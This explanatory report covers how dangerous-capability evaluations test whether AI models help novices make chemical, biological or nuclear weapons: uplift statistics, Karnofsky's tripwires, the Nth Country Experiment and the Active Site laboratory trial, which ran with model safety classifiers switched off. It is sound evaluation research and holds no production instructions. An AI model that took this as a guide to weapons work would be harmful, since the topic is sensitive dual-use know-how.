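# Testing whether an AI model helps people produce weapons of mass destruction: evaluation designs from the ideal experiment to quick question sets

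## What is being tested, and four kinds of test in order of realism

AI developers and governments test new AI models for dangerous abilities, and the ability to help people produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is among those that worry them most. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A direct test would have people try to build a weapon with a model's help, which nobody can allow. All actual tests are therefore substitutes, ranging from weeks of supervised laboratory work to lists of questions that software can mark. They differ greatly in cost and in how much their results prove.

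### A model in the role of expert adviser

The worry behind most of these tests concerns advice. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, put it as the hypothesis that a model could act as a virtual substitute for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the developers whose policies he discusses.)

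He reasons that someone with the right training could make certain weapons on a modest budget and without materials that are especially hard to get, though he notes that experts dispute this for biological weapons. Such a person might also be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. Few people have the training, and even fewer of them want to kill on a large scale. If a model could do the coaching, anyone who wanted to kill on that scale could get it with an internet connection.

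Sceptics doubt that a shortage of skill is what keeps attacks rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a piece of journalism from February 2026, points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks with biological weapons remain extremely rare. Perhaps few people have a motive. This is a serious argument, but it is about how many people would try, which no test of an AI model can settle. Nor can a test settle how well controls on materials would stop someone who had good advice, which Karnofsky concedes also matters. Tests of models address only how much a model changes the chance of success for a person who does try.

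A model might help with planning, acquiring materials, production or release. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side less well than the laboratory side, and most tests concern the design and production of a pathogen. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground gives some reason to test the other stages too. The cult produced a chemical weapon and killed 14 people with it. The toll could have been far higher, but the group had not worked out how to release what it had made. A test of production alone would miss a model that mainly helped with problems of this kind.

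### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than they would without it, using search engines, textbooks and whatever else they have. It can be zero or negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 experts who have experience running uplift studies, calls the term a misnomer because some studies find no improvement.

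Suppose that 5% of novices complete some task with the internet alone, and 25% complete it with the internet and a model. There are three common ways to express the change:

- The gain in percentage points is 25 − 5 = 20.
- The risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other: 25 ÷ 5 = 5. (The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad.)
- The odds ratio compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 25/75 with the model and 5/95 without it, and the first figure divided by the second is about 6.3.

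When success is rare in both groups, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal. They diverge as success becomes more common. For example, a rise from 50% to 90% gives a risk ratio of 1.8 but an odds ratio of 9. Researchers often report odds ratios because the usual statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them, and readers often mistake them for risk ratios.

An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a risk ratio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices answering hard biology questions on a computer were 4.16 times more accurate with AI models than without. That figure is an odds ratio, and the abstract gives no other measure of the difference. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and a little over 17% with them, which is a risk ratio of roughly 3.5 and a gain of about 12 percentage points.

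A risk ratio alone is most misleading when the base rate, the success rate without the model, is tiny. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt. If a model raises the chance of success from 5% to 25%, the risk ratio is 5 and about 200 more people succeed. If it raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.05%, the ratio is still 5, but the expected number of extra successes is 0.4. A rise from 40% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.5 but also produces about 200 extra successes.

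Very low base rates also make the ratio unstable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large laboratory trial run for the research organisation Active Site. In the trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76 with the internet only. The risk ratio is 0.79, which would suggest that the models lowered the success rate, but two more successes among the 77 would have made it 1.18. The 95% confidence interval is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

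The ratio can still be useful because it has no units, which allows comparison across tasks with quite different scoring. For that reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the main measure. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a sign that the model has made an impossible task possible and deserves the closest scrutiny. The idea is sound, but an infinite ratio can easily arise by chance. If none of 76 people in a trial succeed without the model, the true unaided success rate could still be nearly 4%, and a single success in the other group would make the ratio infinite.

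So a useful report gives both success rates and lets readers work out the rest. Karnofsky needs both because he asks whether novices with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they outperform novices without it. If both groups did well, the world would be in danger, but not because of the model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts the unaided success rate among the Active Site trial's most useful results, because experts had disagreed widely about it beforehand. Someone who helped to run that trial wrote the METR post.

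### What a result can and cannot show

Measuring uplift requires a control group, whose participants get the same task and resources but no AI model. It also requires randomisation, which means deciding by chance who gets the model, so that the keener or more skilled people do not all end up in one group. An experiment with both features is a randomised controlled trial. Keeping the control group from using AI takes some work now that search engines put AI answers above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the participants' laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI tools occasionally. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also running the model alone on the same tasks, to see whether people add anything to its answers or merely copy them.

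Participants cannot work on real weapons, so researchers give them proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen because they are hard in the same way as the dangerous one. Researchers always have to rely partly on judgement to decide how well a proxy predicts performance on the dangerous task, because they cannot check it against the real outcome.

Developers and regulators want to learn from these tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire. His example is a model that could advise a college-educated person with no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, well enough to give that person a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This threshold depends on the resulting chance of success, not the size of the increase, so a model that multiplied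 a negligible chance by five would not reach it.

Much of the disagreement about which tests to trust is about the importance of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or watching. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) repeats a biologist's comparison of lab work to making meringues, which rarely come out right the first time because every kitchen differs a little from the recipe writer's. Someone who has never used a pipette may measure badly or contaminate a sample, however good the instructions are. One reader of the post called this a very thin line of defence, because he had learnt to pipette in high school and plenty of people could teach the basics. Tests on a computer will overstate the danger from a model that knows a lot if tacit knowledge is a high barrier, but they may be close to accurate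 if it is a low one.

A test can also rule out a dangerous ability, by showing that the model lacks it, or rule it in, by showing that the model has it. Easy tests can only rule an ability out. Advising someone on making a pathogen requires basic knowledge of pathogens, so a model that cannot answer basic questions about them cannot give that advice. But a model that can answer them may still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. Righetti complains of this "weird one-directionality", which affects nearly all existing tests. When a model does well on them, people still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

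Even a reassuring result rests on an assumption. *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that evaluators who cannot get a model to do the proxy tasks conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability too. That follows only if they tried hard enough, because better prompts, extra training or additional tools may bring out abilities that a hasty test misses. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. For the same reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a test score as a lower bound on what a model can do, with no way of telling how far above that bound its true ability lies.

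### Karnofsky's ranking

Karnofsky listed four designs for testing whether a model is near the threshold. He ordered them from the most relevant, which are also the most expensive and difficult, to the most practical, which give only an approximate answer.

The most realistic test is the ideal experiment, in which determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise try to produce and release an actual weapon. They have basic equipment, public information and the AI model, while a control group has the same equipment and information but not the model. Nobody can run this experiment, but it is the standard for judging the other tests.

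The next most realistic tests approximate the ideal experiment in a laboratory. Participants do physical work that resembles parts of weapons production, preferably the hardest parts, with a harmless substitute for the dangerous material. Researchers may also shorten the tasks. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses a test of this sort as its main example of a "limit eval", the hardest test that one could in principle run and use for decisions.

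Karnofsky's next type of test is a trial in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a messaging service such as Slack. The control group gets no adviser. The transcripts show which steps are hardest and where expert help matters. Researchers can also turn them into quick automated tests, for instance by giving a model a question that a participant asked and comparing its answer with the expert's. This design fits awkwardly in a ranking by realism because it involves no AI model and so gives no direct evidence about any particular one. It does test whether remote advice can get a novice through the work at all, a premise the other practical designs mostly rely on without testing.

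The last and least realistic kind is the simple test, usually a question set, which is a fixed list of questions or short computer tasks that evaluators give the model. These tests are deliberately easier than advising a weapon-maker, so that a poor score counts as evidence of safety. Karnofsky said in September 2024 that most of the tests then in use or in development were of this kind. According to METR, models now outperform experts on most of the biology question sets, so these alone can no longer rule out the danger.

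Karnofsky's description of simple tests includes cases where a model helps a person answer questions, but these desk-based trials deserve their own category, between the laboratory trial and the question set. Participants write plans or solve problems on a computer, some with a model and some without. The trial by Zhang and colleagues is an example. It has a control group and real users, as a laboratory trial does, but like a question set it does not test hands-on skill.

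The table below compares the five designs. The costs for the laboratory trial and the question sets are METR's figures for the Active Site trial and for two biology question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimate) and LAB-Bench. The budget and time for the ideal experiment are those of Karnofsky's imagined attacker, and the hours for the desk-based trial come from Zhang and colleagues.

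| Design | What it measures | Who takes part | What it leaves out | Rough cost | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal experiment | Success at producing and releasing an actual weapon, with and without the model | People with no relevant expertise | Nothing in principle, but nobody can run it | $50,000 for each attempt (hypothetical) | Six months for each attempt (hypothetical) |
| Laboratory trial | Success at physical proxy tasks, with and without the model | Novices; 153 in the Active Site trial | Release, and any difficulty that the harmless substitute lacks | $1.9 million | 8 weeks of laboratory work; over a year for the team of four |
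| Trial with human advisers | How much remote expert advice helps, and at which steps | Novices, and experts in the model's role | The AI model itself | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Desk-based trial | Quality of answers and plans, with and without the model | Novices or experts | Hands-on work | No reliable figure | Up to 13 hours for one task |
| Question set | The model's score on fixed questions | The model alone; experts may supply a score for comparison | Real users, long projects and hands-on work | $0.4 million to $2.9 million to build | Short for each run, once built |

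LAB-Bench cost more to build than the laboratory trial cost to run, so less realistic tests are not always cheaper. But a developer can run a finished question set on each new model at little extra cost, while a trial needs people to do the work again.

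## The ideal experiment and why it cannot be run

The ideal experiment is worth examining part by part, even though nobody will run it, because every practical test departs from it somewhere, and the value of a test's result depends largely on where.

### Who takes part and what counts as success

The participants in Karnofsky's experiment are determined novices. They need to be determined because a volunteer who loses interest after three weeks is a poor stand-in for someone who wants to kill thousands of people, and inexperienced because a trained specialist needs an expert adviser much less.

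Both groups get $50,000 and six months, like Karnofsky's imagined attacker, and neither may consult a human expert. If the control group could consult one, it might get the same help from the expert that the other group gets from the model, and the trial would show little uplift even if the model were an excellent adviser.

Success means producing and releasing one particular weapon, which the organisers choose beforehand. The result therefore applies only to that weapon, and novices who fail might have managed an easier one. A participant who completes every stage but the last also counts as a failure, just like one who never got started. That is the right way to count if the concern is casualties, but it discards evidence that a model is getting close to helping novices succeed.

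The organisers would need a large trial to answer both of Karnofsky's questions: whether novices with the model succeed reasonably often, and whether they succeed more often than the control group. Suppose 1% of novices would succeed unaided and 10% with the model. The organisers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the trial's statistical power) at the usual 5% significance level. At $50,000 each, the participants' budgets alone would come to $10 million. On the same assumptions, about 11 people would release a catastrophic weapon during the trial.

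Nobody can run the experiment because a successful participant could release a real weapon. Containing the release would help, but anyone who succeeded would still go home knowing how to make the weapon. Karnofsky adds that recruiting people and letting them attempt the work could take a long time, so a developer would wait many months for an answer even if the experiment were safe.

### The nearest version that anyone could run

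In August 2024, Righetti described a hypothetical "gold standard" test that keeps as much of the ideal experiment as safety might allow. Non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have AI mentors, and the rest have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, about three months and the use of a secure laboratory resembling a garage set-up. They have to find and adapt a method, buy their own equipment, get past suppliers' checks on customers and teach themselves the practical skills. Anyone who succeeds wins a large cash prize.

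These conditions can be read as answers to objections a sceptic could raise against an easier laboratory trial. The experiment uses a garage because most terrorists have no access to a professional laboratory, whose tools let people skip steps and avoid a lot of troubleshooting. Laboratory work is also only one of the barriers, and an attacker might get stuck on planning or on obtaining materials. Making participants find their own materials partly addresses this. The prize partly replaces an attacker's motivation, which hourly pay does not.

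A third objection is that some viruses are much harder to make than others, so a model might help a novice make a harmless one and still be no use for a dangerous one. Righetti concedes this. The safety measures he suggests are sensible, but they would make the test even less realistic. Participants would work with a virus that organisers knew to be defective and that could cause only mild, treatable illness. An expert would supervise and step in before anything harmful happened, and a trusted team working with law enforcement would handle the most sensitive steps separately. But a supervisor who steps in also tells the participant that something is wrong, which is expert advice, and removing the sensitive steps removes some of the places where a real attacker would fail.

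Righetti argues for such an expensive experiment because the measures a dangerous model would call for, such as withholding it or pausing development, would burden both its users and the developer, and people will not accept that burden on the basis of a question set. He expected developers to keep making their tests gradually harder as models passed the old ones. He warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. His prediction that models might match experts has largely come true for biology question sets. He proposes agreeing in advance on a test that would justify burdensome measures, then working backwards from it.

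One reader of the post asked what would follow if both groups had high success rates. Another replied that safeguards on AI models would then probably not be the way to reduce the risk. That seems right but incomplete, because the case for controlling materials and equipment would also become much stronger.

But a high success rate in the control group may mean only that the organisers picked a substitute virus that was too easy. They would have to repeat the trial with a harder one before concluding that novices can manage a dangerous virus on their own. An easy task also limits how much uplift the trial can show. If 85% of the control group succeed, even a perfect adviser can add only 15 percentage points, and the same adviser might add far more on a task that most people fail without help.

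It is also unclear what success rate should cause alarm. Righetti asks whether 5% would be enough to warrant drastic action, or whether it would take 50%, but gives no figure. Evaluators could run several tests of increasing difficulty, each corresponding to a greater level of danger, but this would multiply the cost of a design that was already more expensive than anything developers had announced at the time.

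### Limit evaluations and what to do when a model passes

The limit evaluation, which Karnofsky proposed in December 2024, is a more general version of the same idea: the hardest test that someone could in principle run and use within a year or so. For chemical and biological weapons, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. (The two proposals are not independent, since Karnofsky thanks Righetti for detailed comments on the paper.)

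He sees two uses for limit evaluations. One is as a backstop. If a new model is suddenly much more capable and passes every easy test, those tests stop giving any information and the developer needs a harder one. This works only if somebody has prepared the harder test beforehand. A test that takes a year to arrange is little use to a developer who discovers a month before the planned release that it needs one.

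The limit evaluation can also serve as a target for quicker tests, even if no one ever runs it. Suppose a novice cannot finish the task unless someone notices their mistakes and explains how to fix them. Then a model that cannot diagnose mistakes from written descriptions will also fail the limit evaluation, and a set of such descriptions is a quick way to test for this. Any team can propose such a test if it can argue that the skill is a prerequisite for the full task.

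A definite target also clears up some vague language. When Karnofsky wrote, one of OpenAI's thresholds referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", and one of Google's to "significantly enabling a non-expert". Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed either threshold. It would be harder to disagree about whether amateurs had completed a specified piece of laboratory work.

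Passing a limit evaluation would not prove that a model is dangerous in the real world, because trial participants work in a controlled setting, while an attacker has to deal with secrecy, suppliers and the police. Karnofsky accepts this but argues that one should still assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and put costly safeguards in place. A limit evaluation is by definition the hardest practical test, so a developer that demanded more proof would have to wait for an actual attack.

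The argument is sound only if the safeguards are worth their cost, and Karnofsky says as much elsewhere in the paper: safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying the model's benefits. His damage figures are very large. He thinks trillions of dollars are plausible for a biological catastrophe, judging by estimates of what COVID-19 cost. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost $2 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. They pay for themselves if that chance was above 0.4% to begin with:

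0.5 × 0.4% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

So people can have good reason to act even if they are quite unsure whether the test result carries over to the real world. But the 0.4% is the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how many people would try to cause one as well as on what the model can do. Someone who thinks almost nobody would try could fully accept the test result and still reject the safeguards.

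### The Nth Country Experiment

There is a partial precedent from the 1960s. US officials worried about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons next, which analysts called the Nth country problem. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designed American nuclear weapons, set out to test how far capable outsiders could get without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified government records, has released the surviving parts of the reports.

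The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their PhDs. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year to take a regular job at the laboratory. Their task was to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon. They could read only open literature and had access to computers and other unclassified technical support. The laboratory gave them security clearances because, under US law, any weapons design information they produced was secret from the moment it existed.

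Much of the effort went into preventing the people in charge from leaking information. The physicists had to avoid classified material, which must have been hard inside a weapons laboratory. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody gave anything away through facial expressions. AI trials have the same problem whenever an expert supervises novices, and few of their precautions are as strict.

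The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work lasted until the spring of 1967 and took about three person-years. Experts judged the result through a "hypothetical test", working out what the device would have done. The physicists learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". By one participant's account, the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

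Most importantly, the experiment lacked a second group that could consult a weapons designer. Everyone worked from public information, as the control group would in an uplift trial. This design suited Livermore's question, which was whether a country could succeed without secrets, but the experiment cannot show how much expert advice would have helped. With only one team, it also cannot give a success rate.

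Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The laboratory was selective in hiring physicists and even more selective with postdoctoral researchers, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also passed over an approach they could have finished much sooner, partly because the harder one was a more appealing problem. Two critics of the experiment pointed out that a government might have cared more about quick results. An AI trial could go wrong in the same way if its participants pursue what interests them rather than what an attacker would want.

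Nobody built anything, either. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), a post on a blog about the history of nuclear secrecy, criticizes headlines that implied otherwise, because a design on paper is very far from a finished weapon. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) notes that access to the nuclear material remains the most significant barrier. The experiment's own report assumed that the imaginary country had a complex of factories and support laboratories, and one appendix estimated that facilities to produce the material would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. Frank thought that knowledge and understanding were much harder to pass on than a few pages of blueprints.

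Outsiders cannot check even the paper result in any detail, because the Department of Energy removed the conclusions about whether the design was practical before releasing the report. The remaining text is good evidence that very able specialists from a neighbouring field could do the intellectual part of the work from public sources. The experiment is also a helpful model for keeping advice out of a trial, but it is weak evidence about what hands-on work novices can do.

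### Novices or experts

The Livermore physicists were far from novices, and Karnofsky cites their experiment when discussing a second tripwire, separate from the one about amateurs. It concerns a model that could help moderately resourced state programmes match a well-resourced team of top experts. A test for it would give people with some expertise tasks that normally require the best specialists. Karnofsky wants both tripwires, while others disagree about which group should come first.

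The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. People who follow these trials share a rough calculation based on the assumption that one person in a million would kill millions if given the chance. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. For the two groups to pose the same danger, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

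Before AI, experts may have been a greater danger than novices. Suppose that an average of 0.2 experts and 300 novices try to produce a weapon of mass destruction, and that each expert has a 50% chance of success and each novice a 0.01% chance. The expected number of successes is then 0.1 for the experts and 0.03 for the novices. If a model raises the experts' chance to 75%, their expected successes rise only to 0.15. If it raises the novices' chance to 10%, theirs rise to 30. These numbers are made up, but they show why a model that could really coach novices would be much more dangerous than one that made experts somewhat better.

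Critics of novice trials reply that the calculation assumes experts and novices are equally likely to want to kill, which there is some historical reason to doubt. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior researcher in the US biodefence programme probably carried out the deadly biological attacks by post in 2001. An expert's attack would also probably do more damage. If experts were 100 times as likely to try as the calculation assumes, the same improvement from 50% to 75% would add five expected successes, compared with about 0.3 from a model that raised the novices' chance only to 0.1%.

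They also argue that people with training should benefit from a given model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. Many of them lack only one or two things, such as experience with a particular technique, and a model could fill a gap like that long before it could teach someone everything. On this view, uplift for experts is an early warning of uplift for novices. A developer that relied on novice trials could keep releasing more capable models until a novice succeeded, by which time experts might have had dangerous help for years.

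This is plausible, but experts may be the first to get something useful out of a model and still gain less from it overall, because they have less to learn. Measuring how much they gain, and how early, requires trials with experts, which have so far mostly involved work at a computer. People between novices and experts may matter most, because those with a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry have some of the training and far outnumber PhDs.

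Researchers often choose novices in large part because it is easier to recruit enough of them. The Active Site trial could take anyone with no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience, and people who know almost nothing have fairly similar levels of knowledge. Experts vary much more. A researcher three years past a PhD and a professor with 20 years in virology both count as experts, yet the difference between them may be larger than any model's effect on either. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but a trial of experts needs more people to detect the same effect, and there are fewer experts to recruit.

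A crossover design needs fewer experts because it compares each person's performance with and without the model. Each expert does one task with only the internet and another, equally difficult task with both the internet and the model. Half of them start with the model. If an ordinary two-group trial would need N people, and the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks is r, a crossover trial needs about N × (1 − r) ÷ 2. With a correlation of 0.8, a crossover trial could use 20 experts instead of 200.

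However, each expert has to do two tasks, and the evaluators have to show that the tasks are equally hard. Experts who use the model in the first task also remember what they learned from it in the second, when they are supposed to work without it. This makes the model look less useful than it is, and the bias grows as the tasks get longer and more like real projects.

Scoring may be harder still. With novices, researchers can set a standard laboratory task and count who completes it. Many experts would complete it with or without a model, so researchers have to measure speed or quality, or find a task that some experts fail. Speed is easy to record, but it is unclear how many days saved should count as dangerous. Only people who know at least as much as the participants can judge quality, and there are few of them. A task that specialists fail is more likely to be dangerous in itself, which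 makes it harder to find a harmless substitute.

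## Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes

According to METR, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments. A laboratory trial can test this directly, but few have been published. The Active Site trial is the largest and longest of them, and it provides most of the public evidence on whether AI models help novices with hands-on work.

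### Choosing the task

The choice of task largely determines what a trial can show. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. They list five properties that a good proxy task should have, in order of importance:

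- Safety. The materials must be harmless, and so must anything that a novice could plausibly make from them by mistake.
- Resolution, meaning that few or none of the control group can finish the task, so that a model has room to help.
- Representativeness. The task should resemble something that the attacker in question would have to do, with equipment that such an attacker would have.
- Segmentation, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next.
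- Objectivity. A measurement should decide who has succeeded, because observers' impressions vary.

Having all five at once is hard. To let people who failed the first part attempt the second, researchers have to give them a finished first part, which no attacker would get. A task that hardly anyone completes unaided leaves plenty of room for a model to help, but detecting a small improvement then requires a huge number of participants.

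Romero-Severson and colleagues think finding a task that is both resolving and representative would take an immense amount of piloting. They recommend starting with a representative task and adding obstacles, such as a tight time limit, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples, to make it harder for the control group. This is practical but risky, because the trial could show uplift only on problems its organisers invented. For example, a model might be excellent at working out that a sample is mislabelled but no help with the manual step that would defeat an attacker.

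Participants also need enough time to fail and try again. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by the Hindustan Times in May 2026, describes troubleshooting a delicate experiment as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. A single attempt at a short task hardly tests this skill, or whether a model can supply it.

Even a well-chosen substitute removes some of the difficulty. Participants in the Active Site trial produced a virus that cannot replicate on its own, which Active Site notes is generally considered simpler to build than some disease-causing viruses. Someone working with a dangerous virus would also have to avoid infecting themselves and keep the work secret.

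### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston. Four in five were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject, but most scored very low on a survey of laboratory experience. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, above the general population's average of 100. About one person in six in the general population scores above 115. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol.

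An independent statistician assigned 77 participants to the group with AI models and 76 to the group with the internet only, using random numbers from a public source so that anyone could check the assignment. The groups worked in separate rooms. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Hong and colleagues treat cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production as the core sequence, because someone making a virus from its genetic sequence would have to succeed at all three.

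The instructions stated the goal of each task but gave no method, and nobody explained the equipment. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as many times as they liked and work on several at once, but had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. The organisers blocked email and messaging, let participants read online forums but not post on them, and told them not to study the tasks at home.

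The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, in addition to the internet. At the start these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. With them on, a poor result might have meant only that they worked. Before the random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models.

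Participants knew which group they were in, but the people marking their work did not. Two coordinators with no role in marking or analysis collected the samples, which carried code names, and mixed the two groups' samples together. Active Site registered its main outcome, completion of the core sequence, before participants started work, and registered a detailed analysis plan before anyone on the research team could see who had been in which group. Registering both in advance matters because, with so many possible outcomes, researchers who look at the results first can nearly always find a comparison that seems interesting.

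The team changed some details along the way. For example, it lowered the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work ended, because it had supplied too little material for anyone to reach the original mark. It did not yet know who was in which group, so it could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and staff at several developers helped with the design. Developers benefit when a study finds their models safe. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design, but the blind marking and the registered plan are more reassuring, because they would have made it hard for anyone to influence the result.

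### What the trial found

Only four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed the core sequence.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three core tasks) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
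| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value that means no effect. The strongest result is for cell culture. If the models made no difference, a lead at least that large would turn up about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% cut-off.

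Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had also planned this analysis, but only as a supplement. It is weaker evidence than the comparison of all 153 people, because those who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several tasks. If the four tests were independent and there were no real effects, testing each at the 5% level would give about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

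The AI group was also faster at cell culture. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. Averaged over the whole trial, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and its successful members typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control group. Hong and colleagues had planned to look at timing as an exploratory outcome. They found no clear difference in speed for the other core tasks. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the models helped with cell culture.

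The result for virus production is harder to interpret because people first had to succeed at cell culture. Of the 53 people in the AI group who did, 14 (26%) also succeeded at virus production, compared with 9 of 42 (21%) in the control group. So part of the AI group's lead in virus production may come from more of its members getting the chance to try.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. In the control group, 14 people succeeded at cloning and 9 at virus production. If the two outcomes were unrelated, fewer than two people would be expected to succeed at both, but at least five did. An average over 76 people is therefore a poor guide to what the ablest or most persistent of them could do, and those few matter most if novices vary as much outside the laboratory.

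### Sample size and what the null result excludes

Active Site planned for a much higher success rate. The number of people needed in each group depends on the success rates without and with the model, p₁ and p₂:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z values depend on the test's significance level and power. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test for improvement at the 5% level, which gives z₁ = 1.645. They wanted 90% power, which gives z₂ = 1.282. The first part of the formula is then about 8.56.

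From pilot work they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The part in square brackets is then 0.393, and the difference between the rates is 0.216, so

n = 8.56 × 0.393 ÷ 0.216² ≈ 72

Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group and aimed to enrol 160 to allow for dropouts. This was large enough to detect the effect they expected, but the control group's success rate was about a third of what they had assumed. They had expected 58.5% of the control group to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Their assumption for cell culture was nearly right (53%, against an actual 55%).

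The table below shows what the same formula gives for other rates. It is only approximate when success is rare.

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 350 |
| 5% | 25% | 50 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,500 |
| 1% | 10% | 105 |

Detecting a doubling from the actual rate would have taken about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take only about 50 per group. The number of people needed depends much more on the gain in percentage points than on the ratio. This makes it easier to test whether a model has crossed a threshold like Karnofsky's, which starts at a 10% chance of success. A trial of a very hard task with about a hundred people per group can detect a jump from 1% to 10%, though it would be far too small to detect a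 doubling from 1% to 2%.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues also calculated its power using the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%. They put it at 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a success rate of about 12%, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to about 17%. So if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would probably not have detected it.

The models may therefore have made a difference even though the trial found no significant one. The interval for the gain from using the models runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which makes a very large effect implausible. By the formula, a trial of this size would have had about a 97% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%. But the interval does not exclude a doubling, or the possibility that the models hindered people.

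Four successes among the 77 people in the AI group are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, so the result does not clearly put that group below 10%. This does not suggest that the models had reached Karnofsky's threshold, which is for a much harder undertaking than these tasks. But ruling out a 10% success rate, even on the proxy tasks, would require more participants or fewer successes.

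### Counting steps and pooling tasks

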